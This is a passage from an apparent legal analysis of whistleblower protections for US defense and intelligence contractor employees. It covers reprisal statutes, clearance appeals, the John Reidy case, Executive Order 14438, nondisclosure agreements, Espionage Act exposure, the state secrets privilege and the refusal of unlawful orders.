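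Section 3234 separately protects employees who report through the urgent-concern procedure or cooperate with an inspector general, as long as they don't unlawfully disclose classified information.

The banned reprisals include dismissal, demotion, suspension, a poor evaluation, lower pay and "any other significant change in duties, responsibilities, or working conditions", as well as threats of reprisal. The 2018 clause on contractor employees applied only to people who worked for contractors. Congress added agency employees in 2022, so an NSA official who recommends that the company fire the programmer can now violate the section. An exception covers some mandatory orders from officials.

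### Who enforces section 3234

The section makes the President responsible for enforcing it, but sets no complaint deadline or standard of proof and lists no remedies. Until 2022, it gave no instructions on how the President should enforce it. Congress then required enforcement to follow the procedures for ordinary federal employees' whistleblower complaints "to the fullest extent possible".

Those employees can take a reprisal case to an independent board, and their agency must justify its action by clear and convincing evidence. If the President's procedures copied that model closely, the programmer would have the same favorable burden of proof as the missile engineer. But the words "to the fullest extent possible" leave room for a weaker version. The model also fits contractor staff badly because it is designed for cases where the government is the employer. Section 4701 lets an agency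 head order a company to rehire someone, but section 3234 does not. An agency that agreed with the programmer might therefore have to rely on its contract, or on the company's wish for future work, to get her job back.

To sue directly under section 3234, a contractor employee would have to persuade a judge to infer a right to sue that Congress did not write. Federal courts seldom do this, and a clause that assigns enforcement to the President makes it less likely. The Congressional Research Service mentions no court that has allowed such a suit, though its report dates from 2019 and does not survey the case law. The employee's best argument would be that in section 3341 Congress expressly declined to authorize some lawsuits over clearances, but it put no similar clause in section 3234. A judge could answer that the lack of such a clause does not create a right to sue.

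### Clearance reprisals

Even if section 3234 worked perfectly, the NSA could end the programmer's career by revoking her clearance. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3341* forbids agency staff from taking, threatening or withholding action on a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure. This ban covers employees of any executive agency's contractors, so it protects the programmer, the missile engineer and an analyst at an Army intelligence contractor.

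Section 3341(j)'s list of recipients differs slightly from section 3234's. In December 2022 Congress added contractor supervisors who are responsible for the subject of a report to section 3234, but it did not change section 3341(j), which still requires the equivalent supervisor to work for the agency. If the programmer reports the interception only to her company's head of compliance, who is outside her chain of command, section 3234 forbids the company to fire her for it, but section 3341(j) may not stop the NSA from revoking her clearance. She would be safer sending the same report to an inspector general, who is on both lists.

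If the NSA revokes her clearance, she has 90 days from the notice to appeal within the agency, so a notice dated 1 March 2027 gives her until 30 May. The agency can accept a late appeal if she has strong evidence that, for example, the notice never reached her. An inspector general then has 180 days to gather the facts and report to the agency head, but can extend that period by stating in writing that the work needs more time. If the agency rules against her, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The section sets no deadline for the agency head's decision or the Director's.

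An agency can also suspend a clearance while it investigates, and the employee cannot appeal a suspension that lasts a year or less. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. Congress told the executive branch to let civil servants keep their "government employment status" during a challenge where practicable. A contractor's employee has no such status, and her company may be unwilling to pay her for a year without work, so she can lose her job before there is a decision to appeal.

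The employee must show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the revocation. The agency still wins if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, that it would have revoked the clearance without the disclosure. Whoever decides the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. If there is a 60 percent chance that the employer or agency would have acted anyway, as in the earlier example, a company loses a section 4701 claim, but an agency wins a clearance appeal even without that deference.

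An agency that finds a violation must return the employee, as nearly as is practicable and reasonable, to the position she would have held without the violation. It can award back pay, benefits, travel expenses and "compensatory damages not to exceed $300,000". The cap is most naturally read as applying only to the compensatory damages. On that reading, if the programmer earned $120,000 a year, spent two years out of work and suffered distress worth $200,000, she could receive $440,000. If the cap covered back pay too, she would get $300,000.

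The section does not authorize judicial review of either appeal or create a right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision. The table below compares the three statutes.

| | Section 4701 | Section 3234 | Section 3341(j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Job reprisals by defense contractors | Job reprisals against intelligence contractor staff | Clearance reprisals by agencies |
| Time to complain | Three years | Not stated | 90 days, then 60 days for a second appeal |
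| Employer's or agency's burden | Clear and convincing evidence | Not stated | Preponderance, with deference to the agency |
| Limit on damages | No cap on damages for distress | Not stated | $300,000 |
| Lawsuit | Yes, after the inspector general stage | Not mentioned | Not authorized |

The two intelligence provisions also do not apply if the agency head or the Director fires an employee at the same time under certain special national security powers and the employee's agency tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. Those powers concern the government's own staff, so this exception probably matters little to contractor employees.

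### The external review panels

An employee whose claim fails within her agency can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3236*, the inspector general may convene a panel of three inspectors general, normally including himself. An inspector general cannot review a decision by his own agency. The panel can hear claims under both section 3234 and section 3341(j), and it has 270 days to finish. ODNI's *The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Issues New Policies and Procedures for External Review Panels* describes new procedures that the inspector general issued in December 2020 to reflect changes in the law since 2013.

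The panel's findings are not binding. If it finds a reprisal, it "may recommend" that the agency head reinstate the employee or reconsider her clearance. The agency head has 90 days to give the recommendation "full consideration" and report what action, if any, he has taken. The Director must tell the President if an agency head fails to report, but not if he reports rejecting the recommendation. The inspector general reports to the intelligence committees each year on the panels' recommendations and the agencies' responses, so an agency that refuses may have to explain itself to Congress.

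The employee also has no right to a panel, because the inspector general can refuse to convene one. Unlike the first stages, a panel gives her a decision by people who do not work for the agency she has accused. An agency head who wants to keep the committees' goodwill might follow the panel's advice, but the law does not require it.

### How a clearance decision can defeat an employment claim

Courts were reluctant to examine clearance decisions long before Congress wrote section 3341(j). In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a civilian worker lost his job at a submarine base because the Navy refused him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not reconsider the merits of the refusal. The board could still check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required steps.

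Lower courts have applied *Egan* to lawsuits that nominally raise other issues. A man named Hegab sued the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency over the revocation of his clearance, alleging unconstitutional motives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”* reports that the judge reasoned he could not tell a real security concern from an improper one without reviewing the merits. *Egan* forbade such review without a clear directive from Congress. Section 3341(j) now bans retaliatory revocations, but its clause on judicial review makes it hard to read as such a directive.

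Suppose the Air Force revokes the missile engineer's clearance after she reports the altered test results, and her company fires her the next day. She sues under section 4701. The company replies that its contract requires a cleared engineer and that it would have fired anyone in her position. She believes the revocation was itself a reprisal. To decide whether she is right, the judge would have to examine why the Air Force revoked her clearance, and *Egan* is an obstacle to that inquiry. The company may then win a case that she would have won if it had fired her without involving the Air Force.

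The order of events can therefore decide the outcome. If the company fires her first and the Air Force revokes her clearance a month later, a jury can consider the company's motives without judging the revocation. She could still recover back pay for at least that first month. Losing her clearance might prevent her from returning to the job, and the company could argue that her back pay should end on the date she lost it.

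Contractor employees have already lost claims for this reason. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a ruling that the Fifth Circuit had no power to hear a former contractor employee's retaliation claim under the False Claims Act. It also cites rulings against federal employees who alleged discrimination. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", which in principle means the government can lose the defense by failing to raise it.

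Gilchrist (2017) is right that intelligence whistleblowers who lose a clearance have no recourse in the courts. She overstates the point when she says they are "left completely without recourse", because section 3341(j) had given government employees an internal appeal since 2014. Her main argument is that these disputes are usually claims of discrimination or retaliation, which judges routinely decide, and do not resemble battlefield decisions. The opposing view is that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone will keep secrets, which the Constitution leaves to the President. The law firm Tully Rinckey takes roughly this position in *Court Denies Judicial Review in Security Clearance Revocation Discrimination Case*.

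Each side's description fits only some cases. Judges have no special skill at predicting whether an analyst with large foreign debts is too great a risk, but whether an official acted against her because she had complained is an ordinary question of motive. However, an agency will usually say it would have revoked the clearance anyway, and a judge cannot test that claim without examining the risk. Congress could let a judge rule on motive alone and send the case back to the agency for a new decision. This would remove the retaliating official from the process, though a second official might reach the same result.

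Constitutional claims have had mixed success. Goldberg, in a *Yale Law Journal* essay, describes an emerging exception for well-supported claims that a clearance decision violated constitutional rights. In October 2024, however, the court in *Lee v. Garland* held that *Egan* barred claims under the First and Fifth Amendments as well as a discrimination claim. In December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) granted an injunction to a lawyer whose clearance the government had revoked. The judge found that the lawyer was likely to succeed, and joined several other judges who had stopped the government from using summary revocations to punish lawyers for their choice of clients. A contractor employee could cite that decision if an agency revoked her clearance without any individual review. If the agency gave a reason specific to her, such as mishandled documents,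 her case would be much more like Hegab's.

### The case of John Reidy

John Reidy worked at the CIA for several contractors and lost two positions there. His case is unusually well documented because the government released his 22-page appeal, though with many passages blacked out. Most of the details come from him, and the CIA's evidence remains secret.

Reidy (2014), in *Appeal to the External Review Panel*, says that he worked on contract at the CIA from January 2005 to January 2009, and that one of his jobs was to identify potential sources. He and his colleagues noticed that sources were abruptly cutting off contact, and he concluded that someone had compromised the operations. He says that he and his boss warned senior managers and that he made at least 25 recommendations, none of which the responsible office adopted. In late 2008 the contractor SAIC told him that it would not renew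 his subcontract, which he blames on complaints from the office he had criticized.

He first complained to the CIA's inspector general about the lost subcontract. In 2010 he sent the office about 80 emails, mainly about favoritism in contracting. By his account, an investigator told him there was no time to look into them, and a later inquiry found that no official had done anything wrong.

By 2011 he was working at the CIA for another contractor, ManTech, and had tried to tell the House Intelligence Committee about the failures. The CIA's congressional affairs office told him that his complaint was not an urgent concern because the Director had already informed the committee. On 9 November a committee lawyer called him. The next day he told CIA, Raytheon and ManTech staff about the call. ManTech fired him on Monday 14 November, one business day later, saying that owning his own company was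 a conflict of interest. He gave the committee about three hours of sworn testimony on 23 November.

Reidy says the committee's lawyer told him that he appeared to have qualified for whistleblower protection. He took this to mean protection against being fired. The committee later explained that it meant only that he had followed the correct procedure for talking to it. His mistake is understandable, because he had to handle the process without a cleared lawyer after the CIA refused to clear his.

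The official findings are few, and none confirms a reprisal.

| Question | Reidy's account | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| Why did ManTech fire him? | It retaliated for his reports | CIA letter, September 2012: ManTech was already discussing his dismissal for other reasons before he mentioned the committee |
| Why did his new clearance process stop in February 2014? | The CIA stopped it on the day it received his reprisal complaint | CIA: another contractor withdrew its request because it would not be giving him the position |
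| Did the CIA investigate properly? | Nobody interviewed him about the 2014 complaint | Intelligence community inspector general: the CIA had not shown that it completed the investigation the directive required |

The CIA's first answer does not rule out reprisal. Even if ManTech was discussing his dismissal before 10 November, the reason could have been the complaints he had already been making to the inspector general for years. He also says that ManTech let two other employees have companies of their own. However, he told the committee's lawyer shortly before the dismissal that nobody had threatened him with reprisal. The evidence is enough to justify an investigation, but nobody outside the government can tell who was right without the files.

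Reidy says that in August 2013 a CIA security officer asked him why he had gone outside agency channels and whether he would do so again. The officer promised a decision on his clearance by early September, but none came. Some later accounts, including Intel Today's *US National Whistleblower Day (July 30)* (2020), say that the CIA revoked his clearance. His appeal says that the agency neither granted nor denied it, so he had no decision to appeal and could not get cleared work.

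The intelligence community's inspector general, Charles McCullough, sent the case back to the CIA. According to Truthout's *Pentagon, CIA Instructed to Reinvestigate Whistleblower Cases*, a reprinted McClatchy report, Reidy had supplied the documents McCullough needed and the CIA had not. McCullough did not decide whether anyone had retaliated, but he did accept Reidy's appeal. Truthout's *Is the Intelligence Community Inspector General Trying to Give Contractors Whistleblower Protections* points out that Reidy had never been a CIA employee, so accepting his appeal suggests that McCullough's office was willing to apply the directive to contractors before Congress did. According to Intel Today, Reidy was still waiting for a result five years after he appealed.

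Reidy's warning looks better supported than his reprisal claim. In November 2018 Yahoo News reported a "catastrophic" failure of a CIA communications system that may have compromised close to 70 percent of operations. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that collects declassified documents, linked the failure to the flaw Reidy had reported. The percentage is weak confirmation, because Reidy's appeal contains nearly the same figure and may be its source. Yahoo's reporting does support his claim that the failure was real and serious, but a correct warning doesn't prove why ManTech fired him.

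If the same events happened today, section 3234 would cover Reidy's reports to the inspector general and the committee, and would bind both the CIA and ManTech. His clearance problem would remain difficult. Section 3341(j) forbids an agency to "fail to take" action in retaliation, which describes an endless delay well. But the time for an appeal runs from notice of a decision, so it would never start if the agency never decided. Reidy could argue that closing the process was a decision. The CIA could answer, as it did in 2014, that the contractor had withdrawn the request.

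### How often agencies find a reprisal

McCullough returned a second case at about the same time. The Army had fired Michael Helms, a civilian in Army intelligence, after he complained to Congress about poor medical care for wounds from a roadside bomb in Iraq. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2010 that the firing was retaliation, but the Army ignored the finding. When Helms complained again, the inspector general's office dismissed his case. US officials told McClatchy that senior managers in that office were accused of overruling their own investigators.

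The only figures that cover several intelligence agencies come from an unfinished review by the intelligence community inspector general's office, which spent six months examining how six agencies had handled 190 reprisal complaints. According to Seenthis' *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, which reproduces press reporting on the review, the agencies had found for the whistleblower in one case. It took 742 days, about four times the 180 days that section 3341's rules allow for fact-finding in clearance cases. A complaint from 2010 was still open.

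The office's acting head, Wayne Stone, stopped the review after learning that one of the inspectors was suing the CIA as a whistleblower. His concern was legitimate, because that inspector had a personal interest in showing that the system failed. But having someone else check the conclusions would have been better than abandoning the work. The count of who had won is less open to bias than the inspectors' opinion of it, because a second person could check it against the same files.

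One in 190 is about half of one percent. Many of the 190 complaints may have been weak. Still, if the agencies were right in all the others they decided, then either real reprisals were extremely rare or the employees who suffered them were unusually bad at proving it. More likely, the agencies judged their own conduct leniently, though only the case files could confirm this.

The review also predates the 2018 law, so it can't show how contractor employees fare under section 3234, and press accounts don't say whether any of the 190 worked for contractors. The annual reports on external panels might include newer results, but the law requires the inspector general to send them only to the intelligence committees and the Director.

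### Recent amendments

Congress has revised these protections several times since 2018, usually in the annual intelligence authorization act, but the act for fiscal year 2026 appears to have left them unchanged. The Senate's original bill would have expanded whistleblower protections, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The final version became part of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), whose table of contents lists an intelligence section on inactive security clearances but none on whistleblowers. A smaller change could still appear under another heading.

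Senator Tom Cotton reported the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 20 May 2026. The bill's proposed deadline for security guidance would not give the programmer a way to challenge her dismissal or recover her clearance.

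## Can the government order a contractor to silence or punish an employee?

John Reidy believed that he lost his subcontract because the CIA office he had criticized complained about him. Contractors depend on their government customers, so an official may be able to get a critic removed just by asking. Sections 4701 and 4712 of the U.S. Code both address such requests. Section 4712 makes a reprisal illegal "even if it is undertaken at the request of an executive branch official", unless the request "takes the form of a non-discretionary directive" and is within the official's authority.

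### Requests and orders

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe a non-discretionary directive as a mandatory order rather than a suggestion. The exception excuses a company's reprisal only if an official gave such an order and had the authority to give it.

Suppose the Air Force's program manager, annoyed by the missile engineer's report about the altered test, phones a vice president at her company and says the program would run more smoothly without her. The company fires her the next day. The exception does not protect the company, because he did not order it to fire her. If he had added that the contract was up for renewal in June, the company would have been under real pressure, but it would still have had a choice. The call may also help the engineer in court as evidence that her report contributed to the firing.

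Now suppose the contracting officer, the official with legal power to manage the contract for the Air Force, writes to the company instead. The contract lets him require the removal of any worker from the program, so he orders the company to remove the engineer by Friday, and it does. The exception probably covers her removal, but it doesn't clearly cover anything more, because the officer controls only who works on his contract. If the company has a suitable opening on another program and fires her anyway, the firing is its own decision. If it has no other work for her, it can argue that her dismissal followed from the order.

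| What the official does | Does the exception excuse the company? |
|---|---|
| Remarks that he would prefer someone else | No |
| Hints that the contract may not be renewed unless she goes | Probably not |
| Orders her removal under a contract clause that allows it | Yes for the removal, less clearly for a dismissal |
| Orders the company to fire her | Only if a law or the contract gives him that power |

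The case is harder when an officer with the power to remove workers uses it to punish one for a protected disclosure. The engineer could argue that no officer has authority to remove someone for a reason Congress has forbidden. The company could answer that the exception depends on the form of the order and the officer's powers, and that it can't investigate his motives before obeying him. The company's point is fair and is the best justification for the exception. But if the company wins, the engineer may have no remedy, because the statute lets her sue the contractor but not the officer or the agency. The agency head can consider disciplining the officer, but that doesn't get her job back. Congress has considered repealing the exception.

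Only executive branch officials can give an order that fits the exception. Honeywell directed a subcontractor to remove a security guard who had reported falsified time records. Because Honeywell is a contractor, its direction could not excuse the subcontractor. The exception could matter more in the Goldbelt case, where the employee alleged that a federal official had directed the removal. An investigator would need to know what the official wrote or said, and which contract term or regulation allowed it.

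### What Executive Order 14438 requires

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) describes the order as the latest of several steps the administration took to prepare for investigations by the new Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027.

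The order requires contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agencies immediately about "any pending or future congressional request" concerning their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has determined are covered by executive privilege, the President's power to keep certain internal discussions from Congress, the courts and the public. Subcontractors have the same duties, and agencies must take steps to make the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors' compliance.

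A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. Section 4 of the order, quoted in Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026), directs agencies to consider terminating contracts and suspending or debarring the contractor. Debarment shuts a company out of new federal contracts, usually for years. Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that these penalties are discretionary and that existing debarment procedures still apply.

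The duty to notify is much broader than the duty to withhold. It applies whether or not Congress is asking for anything privileged, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). The order doesn't define "congressional request," but National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* concludes that the term isn't limited to subpoenas and could include an informal inquiry from a single member. Moore & Van Allen note, however, that the order doesn't require a contractor to get permission to appear before a committee. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister add that it doesn't expressly apply to grants, so a university laboratory with only a federal grant seems to fall outside it.

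Much depends on what the administration does next. The order requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, to issue guidance but sets no deadline. Agencies will probably also write the new duties into their contracts.

### The reasons and the objections

The administration's main reason is confidentiality. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the order's claim that without it, agencies will be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors". The order also accuses some congressional leaders of harassing companies. The White House fact sheet published with it, *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive's Privileges* (2026), presents the order as a defense against "congressional overreach". The order also cites efficiency. It says that if contractors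 answer Congress without consulting anyone, the government may have to go to court separately to defend its interests, and people will duplicate work.

The point about confidentiality has some merit. Contractors attend agency meetings and help draft policy, so privilege would protect little if a committee could get the same documents from the contractor. *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), issued in August by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had already concluded that the privilege can cover communications with people outside the government. The communications must relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect communications with the President or his direct advisers, and be confidential. Few contractor records would meet those conditions. A missile test report, for example, wouldn't meet them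 unless someone had turned it into advice for the President.

The efficiency argument matters mainly because President Trump based the order partly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets presidents set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts that challengers will argue that the Act doesn't authorize the order and that the order violates contractors' First Amendment rights.

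Democrats objected at once. Another National Law Review article quotes Representative Jamie Raskin, who called the order "totally unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", and Representative Robert Garcia, who called it an attack on Congress's right to conduct oversight. The order is only partly unprecedented. According to Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026), earlier administrations also expected contractors to consult the agency and the White House before answering Congress, but the threat of penalties in an executive order is new.

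Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". According to the summary of Tillipman (2026), *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority*, the order forces companies to choose between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow".

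Refusing to comply with a congressional subpoena can be a crime, and prosecutors have five years to bring a contempt charge. Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) considers it unlikely that the current administration would prosecute a company for following the administration's instructions, but the five years run past the next presidential election. The company's defense might also be weak. When the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a former adviser to President Trump, it held that only the President can withhold information on grounds of executive privilege. An agency's view of what is privileged therefore might not protect a company that relied on it. Holland & Knight add that the Justice Department's opinions shielding officials who withhold information on the President's orders don't mention private contractors.

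### What the order means for employees

Executive Order 14438 doesn't mention employees or amend the whistleblower statutes, and an executive order can't override a statute. If the missile engineer writes to a congressional committee on her own initiative, nobody has made a request, and section 4701 still protects her letter.

Her position is less clear if a committee investigator calls her first. The lawyers in the National Law Review think it is uncertain whether an approach to an individual employee counts as a "congressional request". Even if it does, the order makes the company responsible for giving notice. The lawyers advise that companies generally can't require employees to give notice or get approval before a protected disclosure. A company rule that sends all contact with Congress through the legal department could break the statutes unless it makes an exception for such disclosures.

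The employee can also avoid the problem by reporting to an inspector general, because the order covers only requests from Congress. The statutes also list the Government Accountability Office as a recipient, but it works for Congress, so a company might treat its questions as congressional requests.

The statutes give companies no matching protection. Tillipman wrote on X, according to FedScoop, that whistleblower law doesn't protect a contractor from losing its contracts for cooperating with Congress. A company that could lose its main customer has a strong reason to keep its staff quiet, and a manager may act before a lawyer has explained how the company's duties differ from an employee's rights. A manager who tries to frighten a witness risks prosecution for obstructing a congressional inquiry, which is punishable by up to five years in prison, although prosecutors must prove an improper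 purpose.

No court has decided whether an instruction under the order could be the kind of directive that excuses a reprisal, according to the National Law Review. Suppose the White House tells the engineer's company to withhold 12 emails between its staff and Pentagon officials. She has already sent two of them to a committee because she believes they show that an official approved the altered test. The company fires her and says it was following a mandatory instruction.

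The company's argument looks weak under the statute's wording. The exception applies when the official requests the reprisal itself, and the White House asked the company to withhold emails, not to fire anyone. Even if the White House had also demanded her dismissal, the company would have to show that the official had authority to demand it. The order provides for instructions about withholding and for penalties against companies, but it contains nothing about employees that an official could cite as authority.

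The government would have a better argument if it relied on the Constitution instead of the order. Executive privilege comes from the Constitution, so the government could claim that section 4701 can't protect the disclosure of truly privileged emails. President Obama took a similar position in 2013 when he objected to the new contractor protections. But courts have held that the privilege can give way to Congress's need for information. The privilege also wouldn't stop the engineer from reporting what she saw herself, such as the difference between the original data and the altered report.

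### Confidentiality agreements

Companies often make staff sign agreements not to reveal business information. A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.203-19, bars contractors from using such agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators or law enforcement, such as an inspector general. Contractors must put the clause in their subcontracts too. The clause doesn't mention Congress, but sections 4701 and 4712 do. No agreement can waive the rights those sections create, so a company can't defend a reprisal by pointing to an agreement that forbade its employee to write to a congressional committee.

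The clause leaves the government's own secrecy agreements in place. Everyone who receives access to classified information signs Standard Form 312, a contract with the government, not the employer. Signers promise not to give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and the promise still binds them after they leave the company. A signer who breaks it can lose her clearance and her job, and the government can claim any money she earned from the disclosure.

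Standard Form 312 also contains a statement that it doesn't alter existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. Congress's annual spending laws bar agencies from enforcing nondisclosure agreements that lack this kind of statement. Those laws have usually had a separate rule for people outside the government who work on intelligence. These people's nondisclosure agreements can be stricter, but must make clear that they don't bar disclosures to Congress, or to an authorized official, that are essential to reporting a substantial violation of law.

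Nondisclosure agreements have hindered Congress despite these rules. Holland & Knight report that when Senators Chuck Schumer and Patty Murray led an inquiry in 2020, federal contractors replied that their existing agreements limited how far they could cooperate. The contractors weren't necessarily breaking the rule, because the spending laws protect an individual's right to communicate and these replies came from companies. But an employee who read such a reply could easily conclude that she had to stay silent too.

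The statement in Standard Form 312 also doesn't give an employee any new right, and both contractor statutes' limits on disclosing classified information still apply. She has to use an authorized channel, such as the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence staff. The missile engineer could write an unclassified letter telling a committee that someone altered a test report, and offer to give the details to cleared staff in a secure room.

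### Criminal liability

An employee who uses the wrong channel can go to prison as well as lose her job. The Espionage Act, at 18 U.S.C. 793, makes it a crime to willfully give national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, with a maximum sentence of ten years for each offense. Section 798 sets the same maximum for disclosing classified information about codes and intercepted communications, which would include much of what the NSA programmer knows. Taking documents home can be a crime even if she shows them to no one. Under section 1924, a contractor's employee who knowingly removes classified material and intends to keep it at an unauthorized location faces up to five years.

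Neither section 793 nor section 798 has a defense for someone who exposed wrongdoing. Reality Winner, a translator for an NSA contractor, mailed a news outlet one classified report about Russian interference in the 2016 election. She pleaded guilty and in 2018 was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. Her case didn't depend on whether the public benefited from reading the report.

Section 798 makes an exception for information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand". That would help the programmer if a committee required her to testify, but much less if she volunteered the information. Section 793 has no such exception, though she could argue that a cleared committee member is entitled to receive what she reports. She would be unwise to test that argument when an authorized procedure is available. The whistleblower statutes regulate what an employer may do to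 her and give her no immunity from prosecution.

### State secrets

An employee who has followed every rule can still lose her lawsuit because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosing it could harm national security. Once a judge accepts that the evidence contains a state secret, she can't obtain it however badly she needs it, whereas a strong enough need can overcome executive privilege.

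The Supreme Court set out the rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber had crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, and the Court upheld the refusal. Under these rules, the head of the department must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides, sometimes without reading the document, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The accident report became public about half a century later and described poor maintenance. The families argued that it had never contained a real secret, but the courts declined to reopen the case.

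If the missile engineer sues her company, the government isn't a party, but it can intervene to claim the privilege. Suppose a judge accepts the claim for the guidance unit's test data. What happens next depends on the rest of the evidence:

- If she can prove her case with unclassified emails and testimony, the lawsuit continues without the data.
- If she needs the data to show that her belief was reasonable, she can't prove her claim and loses.
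- If the company needs the data for a valid defense, the judge may dismiss the case because a trial would be unfair to the company.
- If the whole dispute is so bound up with secrets that any trial would risk revealing them, the judge may dismiss it at the start.

Employment cases have ended this way. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, sued the agency for race discrimination, and in 2005 the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case. To prove that the CIA had treated him worse than his colleagues, he would have had to compare their secret assignments. A whistleblower's case can be easier to separate from the secrets, because she may need to prove only that she made a report and that her boss punished her for it. But the employer can respond that her report was unreasonable or her work was poor, and she may need details of the program to answer.

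The state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of court, but it doesn't stop an inspector general's cleared investigators from reading that evidence. For an engineer working on a secret aircraft, their investigation may be the only full review of her case. The government decides whether to claim the privilege, even if one of its own officials asked the company to remove her. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the privilege to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but an employee can't enforce that policy in court.

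## Can a contractor employee refuse an unlawful order?

A contractor employee who receives an illegal order can report it under section 4701 of Title 10 or section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, but neither section protects her for refusing to carry it out. Both forbid a company to punish an employee "as a reprisal for disclosing" information to a listed recipient. They also treat taking part in certain legal proceedings as a disclosure, but they don't treat refusing an order as one.

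A 2024 report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs likewise lists protection for refusing illegal orders among the rights that federal employees have and contractor employees lack. Bills pending in Congress would add this protection for contractor employees, which could also matter on a government AI project.

Suppose a supervisor at a missile maker tells two engineers, Ruiz and Cole, to change a failed test result to a pass before the report goes to the Air Force. Ruiz leaves the result unchanged and tells nobody why, and the company fires her for insubordination. Cole emails the Defense Department's inspector general about the order on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday. The company fires him on Friday.

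Ruiz probably has no claim under section 4701, because she disclosed nothing before she was fired. She can still report the order, but a report made after the firing can't have caused it. Krzesni's claim based on the phone call to the federal grant official failed for the same reason.

If the employee had told the compliance manager, "I won't enter a pass because the unit failed," she would have both refused the order and disclosed it, and the statute would have protected the disclosure. Telling only the supervisor who gave the order would have been riskier, since he might not be among the recipients the statute lists.

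### What Cole gains by reporting first

Cole's email is a protected disclosure, like the missile engineer's report to the compliance manager. He was fired four days after sending it, which helps him show that the email contributed to the firing.

The employee still has to link the email to the decision. If nobody at the company knew or suspected that he had written to the inspector general, the email can't have played a part. If he had sent the same message to the compliance manager, he would have given up his secrecy but had evidence that the company knew.

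The company will answer that it fired the employee for refusing an order. Since the statute doesn't protect that refusal, the company can try to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him for the refusal alone.

A federal engineer lost a similar argument in *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* (2009), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal employment cases. Kenneth Pedeleose worked at a Lockheed Martin plant for the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors. He had reported problems in one of its programs to the inspector general. Later he refused to answer questions in an internal investigation, although his commander ordered him to and the inspector general's office told him to comply. The agency suspended him for 30 days. The judges assumed his report was a protected disclosure but upheld the suspension because the evidence of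 his refusal was strong and he barely disputed it.

Cole has a better case than Pedeleose, who could not show that the order he was given was illegal. To use the same defense, the missile maker would have to tell a jury that it fires people who won't falsify test data. Cole could also argue that a company shouldn't be able to rely on such a reason at all. A judge might agree, but would then be protecting refusals, which Congress left out of this section of the law.

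Ruiz's dismissal could also weaken Cole's case. To test an employer's claim that it would have acted anyway, judges look at how it treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers. Pedeleose lost on this point because the colleagues he named had cooperated with the investigation. Ruiz is a much closer match for Cole. She refused the same order and was fired too, although she reported nothing, so the company can use her dismissal as evidence that it would have fired him without the email.

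If Cole wins, he gets the usual remedies for a reprisal, but not a ruling that he may refuse such orders. His supervisor could repeat the order the week he returns, and Cole would face the same choice. The programmer at the NSA contractor is in no better position, since section 3234 also mainly protects employees who make reports or cooperate with inspectors general.

### The right that federal employees have

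If Ruiz had worked for the Air Force itself, she could have had a claim without reporting anything. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), an agency may not punish an employee for refusing an order "that would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The provision does not cover staff of the FBI or the main intelligence agencies.

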